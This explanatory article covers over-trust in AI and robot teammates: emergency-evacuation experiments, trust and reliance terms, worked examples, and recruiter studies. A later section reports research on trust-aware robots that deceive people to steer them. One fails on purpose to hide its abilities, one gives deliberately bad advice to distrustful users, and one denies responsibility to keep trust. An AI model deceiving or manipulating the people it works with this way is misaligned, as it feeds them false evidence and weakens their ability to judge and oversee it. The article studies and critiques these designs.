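# Over-trust in AI teammates: how higher trust can make joint results worse, and how to detect it

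## What it means to trust an AI teammate too much

Over-trust in an AI is the belief that it is more reliable at a task than it is. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, where researchers first saw the problem in automation such as autopilots and alarms. It now applies to anyone who takes advice from a chatbot, works beside a robot or gives tasks to a software agent. People who trust an AI more tend to follow it more often, including when it is wrong, so high trust can make a person and an AI together do worse than the person would alone. The opposite problem, under-trust, leads people to reject good advice.

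In an extreme example of over-trust, nearly three in five participants in a virtual-reality experiment followed a robot into simulated mortal danger after watching it lose its way and admit its mistakes, according to Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger*. The experiment, by researchers at the University of California, Merced, reached the news in December 2026. About 300 university students took part, 홍 (2026) reported for the Korean news site Insight in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*. They entered a digital copy of the real laboratory, accurate down to the red stapler on the desk, and the researchers then staged a fire or a shooting. In the fire, a device around the neck gave off a smell of smoke and a heater blew warm air. In the shooting, participants heard recorded screams and breaking glass.

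A guide robot took two wrong turns before an emergency and acknowledged both mistakes. During the emergency, it told people to follow it, and 59% did, walking past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire. The share was 69% for a humanoid robot and 49% for a robot without human form. When the robot switched off and gave no guidance, every participant fled or hid.

That last figure makes it hard to argue that the students treated the emergency as a game, but some of them may have followed because they thought the experiment required it. The same doubt applies to an earlier study, described in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), in which people followed a real robot during a mock fire even after it had proven unreliable. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers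 had told their 42 mostly college-age subjects that the study was also a test of the robot's ability to guide. Subjects who heard that may have followed the robot simply to play their part.

The Merced laboratory had designed its test to address this objection. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (2023), by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes an earlier version that included only the shooting. In that version, the robot reminded participants that they could go anywhere, followed them for two minutes while they explored, and later explained that any visible exit would take them to the next building. If the 2026 experiment kept those steps, obedience to the experimenter accounts for less of the 59%.

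The figure probably does not apply to calmer settings. CBS News reported that people in the Georgia Tech research were less likely to trust a faulty robot in simulations without an emergency. The Merced researchers attributed much of the effect to extreme stress, which narrows attention and increases the urge to rely on others.

### Trust, reliance and compliance

The 59% figure measures what people did, which is different from what they believed about the robot, so the two need separate terms.

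Trust is an attitude, the extent to which a person expects the AI to serve them well when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the AI's answer or action stand, whatever the person feels about the AI. Compliance is a narrower behaviour, following a particular recommendation from the AI. UC Merced reports that in one of the Merced laboratory's studies, over half of the participants delayed leaving because a robot had told them to stay, which is compliance. A shop owner who lets an AI assistant's replies go out to customers without reading them is relying on the assistant, even though it has recommended nothing.

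Trust in a system and reliance on it can occur separately. Someone who thinks highly of a navigation app may still drive to work from memory because they know the road. A traveller who speaks no Japanese and has a low opinion of a translation app will still order dinner from its version of the menu if they have nothing better. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, points to such reliance without trust, and also to people who place high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them.

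In experiments, people's attitudes toward an AI often match their behaviour, but not reliably enough to infer one from the other. Georgia Tech describes work by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni in which people rated humanlike agents better but were more likely to obey an AI that sounded robotic. In the Merced experiment, by contrast, more people followed the humanoid, and participants who liked the robot were also more likely to go with it into danger.

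### Too much, too little, and about right

Five further terms describe how trust and reliance go wrong, and what it would mean for trust to be right.

| Term | Meaning | Example with a navigation app |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | Believing the AI more reliable at the task in hand than it is | A driver thinks the app knows of every road closure; it misses one in five |
| Under-trust | Believing the AI less reliable at the task in hand than it is | A driver thinks the app guesses at traffic; its forecasts are nearly always right |
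| Over-reliance | Accepting the AI's answer in a case where it is wrong | The driver follows the app to a closed bridge |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting the AI's answer in a case where it is right | The driver ignores a detour and sits in the jam |
| Calibrated trust | Trust that matches the AI's real reliability, overall and from one kind of case to another | The driver counts on the app for traffic and checks closures elsewhere |

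Over-trust is a belief, while over-reliance happens in a single case. Confusing them can mislead, because a user can over-rely on an AI without over-trusting it. Suppose an AI is right nine times in ten, and a user knows this but can't tell which answers are wrong. If the user accepts every answer, they over-rely in one case out of ten despite knowing how accurate the AI is. Overruling the AI at random would make the results worse.

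This user lacks discrimination, the ability to tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis treat discrimination as central to what researchers call appropriate reliance, which requires a person to recognise bad advice and then act on that recognition. By this standard, accepting every answer from a highly accurate system is inappropriate even when the results are good. That seems strict for someone who cannot check the answers, since accepting them all may be the best option available. Still, the standard identifies a real weakness, because a person who accepts every answer adds nothing when the AI fails.

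Calibration has a similar problem, because trust can match an AI's average accuracy and still be wrong for nearly every case. Suppose an AI reads invoices, four-fifths of them printed and the rest handwritten. It gets 98% of the printed ones right and 58% of the handwritten ones, or 90% overall. A clerk who expects 90% accuracy on every invoice is right about the average, but trusts the AI slightly too little on print and far too much on handwriting, where checking would be worthwhile.

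Papers use different terminology, which affects how to read their results. Holbrook and colleagues define overtrust as a mistaken belief in which a person underestimates the harm that following a robot could cause, the chance that its recommendation is faulty, or both. They measure it by how far people follow the robot. By the definitions above, they measured over-reliance and inferred over-trust. The inference is reasonable because participants had just seen the robot go wrong, but a frightened person might also follow a robot they do not much trust.

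UC Merced's *Study* (2024) describes an earlier experiment at the same university that tested the belief more directly. About two-thirds of participants let a robot change their minds in simulated life-or-death decisions, even though the researchers had warned them that it had limited abilities and could be wrong. Its advice was in fact random, so any weight people gave it was too much.

### Where the ideas come from

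Much of this vocabulary goes back to Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's 1997 paper *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse*. They define use as an operator's choice to switch automation on or off, misuse as relying on it too much, and disuse as neglecting it. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a job without regard for the effect on the people left working with the machine. The pairing of misuse with disuse matters most here, because it treats too much reliance and too little as two ways of misjudging how much to rely on automation.

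Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, built on that pairing. They describe misuse as the failures that follow when people unwittingly violate the assumptions on which the automation depends, and disuse as the failures that follow when people reject what it can do. Either can compromise safety and lose money. They argue that people respond to technology socially, and that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand fully or when nobody foresaw the situation. Designers should therefore want people to rely on a system when it deserves it, which sometimes means relying on it less. Lee and See acknowledge that treating reliance as a yes-or-no matter is a simplification. The terms in the table simplify in the same way, since a person can accept half of what an AI proposes.

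Over-reliance can come from automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own weighing of the evidence. This bias leads people to act on a wrong recommendation despite plain contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

Complacency is a failure to monitor a system. When the system has worked well for a long time and other tasks compete for attention, the person checks it less and less, and so isn't watching when it makes an error.

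Under-reliance has its own causes. Raees and Papangelis mention people's confidence that they can decide without advice, and algorithm aversion, a tendency to regard a system's advice as inferior. Over-reliance and under-reliance can occur with the same AI, when some users accept all of its advice and others accept none.

### What makes an AI a teammate

An AI counts as a teammate here if it advises a person, shares a task with them or acts on their behalf. Most laboratory studies concern advice, where the AI offers an opinion and the person makes the final decision. Shared tasks are more physical. Kennesaw State University's *New research examines trust in AI as first responders train* (2026) describes work by the psychologist Hansol Rheem, who uses virtual reality to study how people train and perform alongside a robot, to help prepare emergency responders for mass-casualty disasters. An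 AI that acts on someone's behalf might book their travel or change their code, and the person may see only the finished result.

Over-reliance takes different forms depending on the AI's role. With an adviser, it means accepting a wrong answer; with a partner in a shared task, it may mean failing to step in when the partner does the wrong thing; and with an AI that acts alone, it can mean simply not checking what the AI did. The word "teammate" may also do harm. According to 홍, the Merced researchers argue that the instinct to lean on others under stress works against people once they see an error-prone machine as a well-meaning colleague.

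Joint performance is how well the person and the AI do the task together. A figure for it means little without something to compare it with, and there are three yardsticks:

- **The person alone.** If the pair does worse than this, the person would have been better off without the AI.
- **The AI alone.** If the pair does worse than this, the person's involvement is lowering the score.
- **The better of the two.** A pair that beats this has achieved complementary performance: together they do better than either could separately.

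Suppose a person gets 70 cases in a hundred right, an AI gets 80, and the pair gets 76. A vendor can truthfully advertise an improvement of six cases over unaided work. The pair is still four cases short of what the AI would have managed with nobody overruling it. Both comparisons are correct, and they answer different questions. Someone deciding whether to give staff the AI needs the first, while someone deciding whether a human check improves accuracy needs the second. (There can be other reasons to keep a person involved, such as legal responsibility.)

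In the Merced experiment, all the participants fled or hid when they had no guidance. The robot's route led into danger, so it would score zero on its own. With the robot guiding them, at most 41% of participants stayed out of danger, so the pair did better than the robot alone but far worse than the person alone.

*Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (Wagner, 2024) describes trust as often a necessary precursor to using a robot correctly, but also reports that people tend to trust robots too much. The two Merced robots show how both can be true. Choosing the humanoid as a guide because more people follow it would send 20 more people in every hundred towards the danger in that building. In a smoke-filled building where people could not find the way out but the robot could, the same choice might save those 20 people. The number of followers would be the same in both buildings,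 and people's trust ratings on the way in might be the same too. A trust score alone therefore cannot show that an AI teammate is a success, and trust is worth raising only where it improves results.

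## Why more trust can lower joint performance

Greater trust can lead a person to accept more of an AI's answers. Accepting an extra right answer helps only if the person would otherwise have got the case wrong, and accepting an extra wrong answer hurts only if the person would otherwise have got it right. More trust therefore lowers joint performance when the extra answers accepted cause more errors than they prevent. Trust can also lower accuracy by leading people to work less hard on their own answers.

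### An invented example

Suppose an inspector and an AI each judge 100 metal castings as sound or unsound. The inspector judges each casting before seeing the AI's answer, then makes the final decision. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Who is right | Castings | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 58 | Right |
| Only the AI | 22 | Right if the inspector sides with the AI |
| Only the inspector | 12 | Right if the inspector sticks to their own answer |
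| Neither | 8 | Wrong |

Working alone, the AI would get 80 castings right (58 + 22) and the inspector would get 70 (58 + 12). Because there are only two possible answers, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. The example assumes that the inspector never changes an answer the AI agrees with, so trust can affect the result only in the 34 disagreements (22 + 12).

Call c the rate at which the inspector sides with the AI in disagreements where it is right, and w the rate at which the inspector sides with it where it is wrong. The number of correct decisions is then:

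Joint score = 58 + 22c + 12(1 − w)

At first the inspector is fairly good at spotting the AI's mistakes, with c = 0.8 and w = 0.3. The score is 58 + 17.6 + 8.4 = 84.0, which is better than either could manage alone. (The fractions are averages over many batches of castings.)

The supplier then rewrites the AI's messages in a more confident tone without changing any of its answers. The inspector trusts it more, so c rises to 0.95 and w to 0.9, and the score becomes 58 + 20.9 + 1.2 = 80.1. The inspector now rejects only 1.1 of the AI's right answers per batch instead of 4.4, a gain of 3.3 castings, but accepts 10.8 of its wrong answers instead of 3.6, a loss of 7.2.

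More trust therefore helps only if 22 times the rise in c exceeds 12 times the rise in w. Since 22/12 is about 1.8, the score falls if w rises more than about 1.8 times as much as c, and here it rose four times as much. For another task, 22 and 12 would become the number of cases that only the AI gets right and the number that only the person gets right.

This inspector had little to gain from extra trust. With c already at 0.8, accepting all the AI's right answers would add at most 4.4 castings, while accepting all its wrong ones would lose 8.4. A less skilled colleague with c = 0.5 and w = 0.3 scores 77.4 but would score 80 by accepting every answer. How much a user should defer to the same AI can therefore depend on the user's skill.

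Comparing the pair with an unaided inspector would not reveal the loss, because the pair's score of 80.1 is still ten castings better. The pair also beats the AI alone by a tenth of a casting, so it meets even the tougher standard of complementary performance used in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The loss shows only in a comparison with the pair's earlier score of 84.

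People working with an AI usually do better than people working alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that pooled 106 experiments. The gain was 0.64 standard deviations, and the shortfall was 0.23. The pooled figures don't show how much of that shortfall came from too much trust and how much from too little.

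### When more trust helps

If the inspector cannot tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice, and so sides with it equally often whether it is right or wrong, then c = w and the score is 70 + 10c. The score rises with trust, from 70 when the inspector always ignores the AI to 80 when the inspector always defers to it. A more confident tone from the AI would therefore raise this inspector's score, and a warning to be sceptical would lower it.

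Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, proved a general version of this for yes-or-no decisions. If people can't tell right advice from wrong, and the AI is right more than half the time, their expected accuracy rises linearly with the share of advice they follow, up to the AI's accuracy. Their line starts lower than the inspector's because they count every recommendation, including those the person already agreed with, and because rejecting one means giving the opposite answer. For an AI that is 80% accurate, expected accuracy rises from 20% when people follow none of its advice to 80% when they follow all of it.

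Schoeffer and colleagues point out that a new feature, such as an explanation beside each recommendation, can raise accuracy simply by getting people to follow the AI more. Higher accuracy is therefore not evidence that users have become better at catching the AI's mistakes.

More trust can therefore do harm only if a further condition holds. The person may have some ability to tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong, and lose the benefit of it by trusting the AI more, as the inspector did. Without that ability, more trust can still do harm if the AI is right less often than the person when they disagree, or if some errors are more serious than others.

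Swapping two numbers in the table shows the effect of a weaker AI. There are now 12 cases where only the AI is right and 22 where only the inspector is, so the AI alone scores 70 and the inspector alone scores 80. If c = w, the joint score is 80 − 10c, so every rise in trust lowers it. Raising both rates from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the score from 75 to 71.

When some mistakes cost more than others, more trust can reduce the number of mistakes but raise their total cost. Suppose that in the original table, all 12 of the AI's lone mistakes are missed cracks, which cost $300 each to put right, and the inspector's 22 lone mistakes are false alarms, which cost $100 each. When c = w = 0.5, mistakes in disagreements cost $1,100 in false alarms and $1,800 in missed cracks, or $2,900 in total. Raising both rates to 0.9 cuts the cost of false alarms to $220 but raises the cost of missed cracks to $3,240,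 for a total of $3,460. The pair makes 21 mistakes instead of 25, but they cost $560 more.

The turning point is again 22 divided by 12. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, this inspector should trust the AI less, even though the AI is the better judge. Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs because a count treats every mistake as equally serious. Their method, which is useful for scoring a test, separates the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little from the loss from failing to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

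### When trust reduces effort

Someone who trusts an AI may also put less work into their own answer. The example so far has assumed that the inspector examines every casting as carefully as before, and that trust changes only how the inspector resolves disagreements with the AI.

Suppose the inspector starts giving each casting only a quick glance. The inspector now gets wrong 8 of the 58 castings that both used to get right, and 6 of the 12 that only the inspector got right. The table becomes 50, 30, 6 and 14. Even if the inspector sides with the AI at the same rates as before (c = 0.8 and w = 0.3), the score falls from 84.0 to 78.2, below the 80 the AI would score alone. A tester who tracked only c and w would miss this drop.

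The economic model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) shows how a better AI could lower joint performance. A recruiter can either act on the AI's opinion of a candidate or spend effort checking to find the right answer for certain. Suppose checking costs the recruiter a tenth of what a right decision is worth. If the AI's opinion has a 15% chance of being wrong, the recruiter checks and makes the right decision. If a better AI cuts that chance to 5%, the recruiter stops checking and is wrong 5% of the time. As the AI improves from useless to perfect, joint accuracy first falls and then recovers.

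The recruiter in this model knows exactly how good the AI is, so they don't over-trust it. They choose to accept an occasional mistake rather than check constantly, which may be bad for the employer. Reduced effort therefore doesn't prove that someone is mistaken about how good the AI is.

A mistaken belief makes matters worse, and Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates by how much. An independent researcher, Lijo treats checking an AI's draft as a search, in which the chance of finding an error grows with the time spent looking. A worker who thinks the AI errs m times less often than it does will stop looking too early. As long as the AI is bad enough that this worker still does some checking, the loss per task is:

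κ(m − 1 − ln m)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is present, and ln is the natural logarithm. If κ is five minutes and the worker underestimates the error rate tenfold, the loss is about 33 minutes per task. The worker wouldn't notice this loss, because in Lijo's example the work itself takes about 12 minutes less. Whoever has to deal with the errors later bears the loss.

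Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only seven minutes by the same formula, and Lijo advises anyone unsure about an AI to err on the side of suspicion. That advice assumes that checking never does harm. Lijo's worker finds real errors or finds nothing, but the inspector can reject a right answer. For someone with poor judgement, too much suspicion could be the worse mistake.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, find a similar asymmetry in a different model, where a worker divides limited effort among many projects. Workers who overrate the AI reduce their effort so much that, over some range of AI capability, a better AI lowers their total output. Workers who underrate the AI still gain as it improves, but more slowly.

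### Dell'Acqua's recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua also tested the effort argument on people, and the result is among the best-known evidence that a better AI can lower joint performance. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing website and gave each of them 44 job applications for a software engineering post. The recruiters had to choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could compare every decision with the applicant's test score. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

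Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without an AI or with one that was about 75%, 85% or more than 99% accurate, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. Everyone judged four applications unaided, and recruiters with an AI then practised with it on eight more. They learned after each of these decisions whether they had been right. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 people who failed an attention check and analysed only decisions on the last 32 applications, 5,184 in total.

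| AI's accuracy | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20.2 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 seconds |

(For the groups with an AI, the last two columns add Dell'Acqua's estimated differences to the average for recruiters without one.)

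Recruiters with the 75% AI did one percentage point better than those with the 85% AI, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.52). The main finding is based on a second measure, which Dell'Acqua had also registered in advance. It combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. Recruiters with the weaker AI scored about 7.4 and those with the stronger one about 7.2, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with extra controls).

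The difference in time is much clearer, though it doesn't quite fit the title. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, but the 75% AI made people slow down. They did not open noticeably more sections of each application, so they may have spent the extra ten seconds thinking over doubtful advice.

Popular accounts overstate the result. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the findings "clear and striking" but doesn't mention that the plain accuracy scores were nearly equal. A passage from Ethan Mollick's *Co-Intelligence*, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, says recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. Dell'Acqua's estimates show the recruiters with the high-quality AI scoring about two points higher.

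Collins draws almost the opposite lesson from the experiment: the recruiters relied on the better AIs too little. Those with the 85%-accurate AI scored about 74%, so they would have gained eleven points by accepting everything it recommended. Those with the near-perfect AI lost even more points by overruling it. The recruiters may still have made less effort, since people can overrule an AI often and carelessly, but these results make the experiment a poor example of too much deference harming a team.

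Collins also notes that, besides giving different percentages, the instructions described the 85% AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes" and the 75% AI as performing "well" with "some mistakes". Any of these phrases might have affected how carefully people worked. Because the experiment varied both the quality of the AI and its description, it can't show what would happen if people came to trust the same AI more.

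### What later work has found

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tests more directly whether lost effort outweighs good advice. Online participants judged whether factual statements were true, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability. Seeing the estimate reduced effort. The share of statements for which people consulted an outside source fell from 69% to 63%, and the time spent on each statement fell from about 48 seconds to 45. But accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.3%.

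People reduced the time they spent on a statement most when the AI was confident. They spent seven seconds less if the AI gave the statement more than a 75% chance of being true, and one second less if the AI was unsure. Spending less time barely affected the quality of what they found out for themselves, except on statements the AI rated as probably false.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried making the AI less informative, which should help if precise advice makes people put in less effort. Participants who saw only one of three broad probability levels scored 72.5%, about the same as those who saw the exact estimate, and worked no harder. In this task, then, the effort people saved would have improved their results little. Participants also gave the AI's confident estimates too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own knowledge.

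On other tasks, people have done worse with bad advice than with none. Lijo describes an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a problem chosen to be just beyond what the AI could do well. Consultants with the AI finished faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that radiologists' accuracy dropped from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms. Neither result isolates trust as the reason, and Lijo points out that the consultants may have done little checking because an error in an experiment would have few consequences for them.

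The link between trust and checking is uncertain. In a survey of chatbot users, *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) found practically no correlation between how much people trusted the chatbot and how much they verified its answers (r = 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). The survey can't rule out a weak link, and because it compared different people at one moment, it doesn't show whether a person checks less as their trust rises. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that someone who reports high trust has stopped checking.

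Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, said they checked the AI's work less when they were short of time or when little was at stake, and some did so deliberately. Repeated success also made further checking seem less worthwhile. One participant said that finding an AI had cited an article that did not exist "snapped me out of it", and started checking more carefully again.

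## A robot that does better when it is trusted less

An AI that is bad at one part of a job can sometimes get better results by lowering people's trust in it. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) reached this conclusion in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, using a model of a person and a robot clearing a table. They calculated how the robot should behave to earn trust and how it should behave to get a high joint score. The robot that aimed for trust scored lower. They tested part of the model on people, but this result comes from a simulation.

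### The task and its rewards

The table holds three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it carry on or steps in and picks up the object. Each outcome earns or loses points for the team:

| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tries and succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot tries and fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
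| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There is no penalty for dropping a bottle because it is sealed, but a dropped can spills fish on the floor and a dropped glass breaks. There is no reward when the person steps in, because they have had to do the robot's work.

If the robot succeeds with probability p, letting it try gains an average of 2p − 4(1 − p) points for the can and 3p − 9(1 − p) for the glass. These values are positive when the success rate is above 2/3 for the can and above 3/4 for the glass. A failed attempt with a bottle loses no points.

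Now suppose the robot fails with the glass nine times in ten. Letting it try then yields an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points. The other four objects are worth only 5 points in total, so relying on the robot for the glass loses more points on average than the robot can earn from the rest of the table.

### Trust as a hidden quantity

Chen and colleagues model the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A Markov decision process describes a series of choices mathematically by specifying the possible situations, the actions available in each, the chance that an action leads from one situation to another, and the resulting reward. Solving it gives a policy, a rule for choosing the action with the highest expected total of immediate and later rewards. "Partially observable" means that the planner cannot observe the whole situation, so it assigns a probability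 to each possibility and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in.

The robot can see which objects remain but not how much the person trusts it, which the planner represents as a number from 1 to 7. If the person steps in when the robot reaches for the can, the planner assigns a higher probability to low trust. An action that earns few points may still be worth taking because it reveals something about the person's trust or changes it.

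After each object, trust changes according to what happened:

New trust = α × old trust + β + random noise

This is a linear Gaussian model, meaning a straight-line relationship plus noise that follows a bell curve. The values of α and β, and the amount of noise, depend on the outcome, such as a success with the can or an intervention on the glass. Chen and colleagues estimated these values from the responses of 222 people online, who watched videos of the robot and answered Muir's trust questionnaire after each object. Success raised trust, and failure lowered it, especially when it had been high. Interventions left trust about the same or slightly lower.

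Trust then sets the chance that the person steps in. The model first converts trust into b, the person's belief that the robot will succeed with the object in question, and then weighs what is at stake:

b = S(γ × trust + η)

Chance of letting the robot try = S(b × points for success + (1 − b) × points for failure)

S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a curve that turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming one half. The values of γ and η differ between objects, so the same person can be confident about a bottle and doubtful about the glass. Putting some beliefs into the second formula gives these chances of letting the robot try:

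| Belief that the robot will succeed | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 27% | 5% |
| 75% | 68% | 62% | 50% |
| 90% | 71% | 80% | 86% |

Trust therefore matters most for the glass, where a mistake has the worst consequences. However, including trust in the model only slightly improved its fit to people's choices. The log-likelihood (higher is better) rose from −156.40 to −153.37, and the model needed extra parameters. Chen and colleagues attribute the generally poor fit to large differences between people.

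### A robot that never fails

The tests on people compared the trust-aware robot with a short-sighted one that ignored trust and went for the most valuable objects first, beginning with the glass. The trust-aware robot began with the bottles, which people would let it try even if they had doubts, and left the glass until last. Both robots succeeded at everything they tried.

In an online experiment with 201 people, participants working with the trust-aware robot stepped in 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. In a laboratory experiment with a real robot and 20 people, participants working with the trust-aware robot never stepped in on the can and did so 71% less often on the glass. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly higher in both experiments (p = 0.006 online and p = 0.004 in the laboratory).

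These experiments show a remedy for under-trust. When a robot never fails, every intervention is a mistake, so more trust can only help. The order of the objects mattered because it gave people evidence of the robot's ability before the risky part. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots, so a tester who compared only average trust scores would have missed the benefit.

### A robot that usually breaks the glass

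Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot with a 90% chance of failing with the glass. Its best policy was to start with the glass, because trust is lowest then and the person is most likely to take over. A reliable robot should instead leave the glass until last. Neither policy requires the robot to deceive anyone.

The researchers then let the robot fail on purpose and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The robot reaches for the can first, to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person steps in, trust is already low and the robot goes for the glass. If the person lets it carry on, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles and then reaches for the glass. By then, the person is likely to take over.

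With the smaller reward, deliberately failing with all three bottles loses at most 0.9 points, while letting the robot try the glass loses 7.8 on average. The failures are therefore worthwhile if they make the person about 12 percentage points more likely to take over the glass. With the original reward, they would lose 3 points and would have to make the person 38 percentage points more likely to take over.

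A robot whose goal is to maximise trust behaves differently. It starts with the glass, both because the person may step in and never see it fail, and because an early failure damages trust less than a later one. After that it has no reason to fail on purpose.

Over 10,000 simulated runs of each policy, the robot that maximised reward scored −1.36 on average and the robot that maximised trust scored −1.65. The simulations used a model based on data from people, but no person worked with either robot. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but researchers can run a simulation as many times as they like, and with enough runs even a tiny difference becomes significant. The published test statistic implies that the gap is only about 0.06 standard deviations, which is very small compared with the variation between runs.

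Both scores are also negative, while a person who ignored the robot and cleared the whole table would score zero. The simulated robot cannot leave the glass to the person, because it has to reach for every object eventually and the arm it represents cannot speak. A robot that could leave the glass would keep its points for the bottles and the can and would beat both policies. The simulation therefore supports the claim that maximising trust can lower joint performance, but it is a weak argument for making a robot fail on purpose.

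### The case against failing on purpose

A robot that drops a bottle it could have carried gives the person false evidence about its abilities. Danaher distinguishes three forms of robotic deception in *Robot Betrayal*. Staged failure fits the one called hidden state deception, in which a robot conceals an ability or internal state. People who discover the concealment may feel betrayed.

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, asked 498 people to judge one of three stories, each about a different form of deception. Participants rated hidden state deception, in which a robot hides an ability, the most deceptive and approved of it least. But the robot in that story was a cleaner secretly filming a guest, which is objectionable for other reasons. Participants generally approved of a robot carer that told a woman with Alzheimer's disease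 that her dead husband would be home soon. A robot that fakes clumsiness to save a wine glass hides an ability, as the cleaner did, but is trying to help, as the carer was, so the study doesn't settle how people would judge it.

Another practical objection is that staged failures would stop working as evidence once people knew about them. Chen and colleagues assume that people do not expect the robot to deceive them. Telling people in advance can also lower their trust. In *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025), a study of displays that vehicles use to communicate with people outside, participants who knew that the display might deceive them trusted it less, whether or not it deceived them.

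Even if people don't realize the failures are deliberate, the failures might not lower trust by the amount the planner predicts. The table-clearing model doesn't distinguish new failures from repeated ones. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) reports an experiment in which 54 people solved puzzles alongside a robot. Repeating the same kind of failure damaged trust less than a mixture of failures did, so three dropped bottles could reduce trust less than the model predicts. And in the Merced emergencies, most participants followed a robot they had just watched take two wrong turns.

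The model also treats trust as a single number for the whole robot. When the robot drops bottles, the person comes to doubt even the jobs it does well, though the only problem is the glass. A robot that states its limits, as *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends, could lower the person's confidence about the glass alone.

In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) tested a robot that acted badly on purpose. Only ten people took part, each sharing control of an on-screen cart with the robot to keep a pole balanced upright on the cart. One version of the robot unbalanced the pole at the start to get the person to do more of the work. People did do more, but the pole stayed upright for less of the time. They also came to believe, wrongly, that the robot's goal was not to keep the pole upright, yet felt they understood this version about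 as well as the helpful one. Losey and Sadigh suggest that such behaviour could be useful in rehabilitation, where a machine that helps too much leaves the patient with too little to do.

A planner may also learn to mislead people simply because its model of their behaviour is wrong. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that searches buildings for threats and advises a person whether to put on protective gear. If the planner's model predicted that a distrustful person would do the opposite of what the robot advised, the best policy when trust was low was to give bad advice deliberately. If the model predicted that such a person would ignore the advice and use their own judgement, the robot no longer gave manipulative advice.

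Their remedy was an extra reward for gaining trust, which shrank as the mission went on. For people who began with fairly high trust, it barely affected the mission score. For people who began with low trust and really did do the opposite, it raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered the average score from −768 to −833 when the robot's sensors were accurate. This is another simulated case of higher trust with a worse result, though here the better result depended on manipulation. (The paper describes the finding by Chen and colleagues that maximising trust may not help as the result of a human-subject study, which it was not.)

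Rewarding a robot for being trusted doesn't guarantee that it will be honest either. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimates that after a robot fails, a person with high trust in it has a 0.88 probability of keeping that trust if the robot denies responsibility, and 0.83 if it explains in detail. The gap is small, but a robot built only to preserve high trust would deny responsibility.

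### Later planners

Researchers have tested the complete policies of some later planners on people, whereas Chen and colleagues tested theirs in simulation. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2021) studied a supervisor who can either watch a robot or do other work. The robot knows a more efficient route than the one the supervisor expects, but a supervisor who sees it take that route may think it has gone wrong and stop it. The trust-aware robot takes the expected route while trust is low and the more efficient one once trust is high.

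The researchers recruited 79 people to test four versions of the robot. The version that always took the expected route gained trust fastest, but its average penalty, which included the time people spent watching it, was 3,170, compared with 156 for the trust-aware robot. The reported significance test seems to treat each person's ten rounds as separate observations, which would overstate the certainty of the result.

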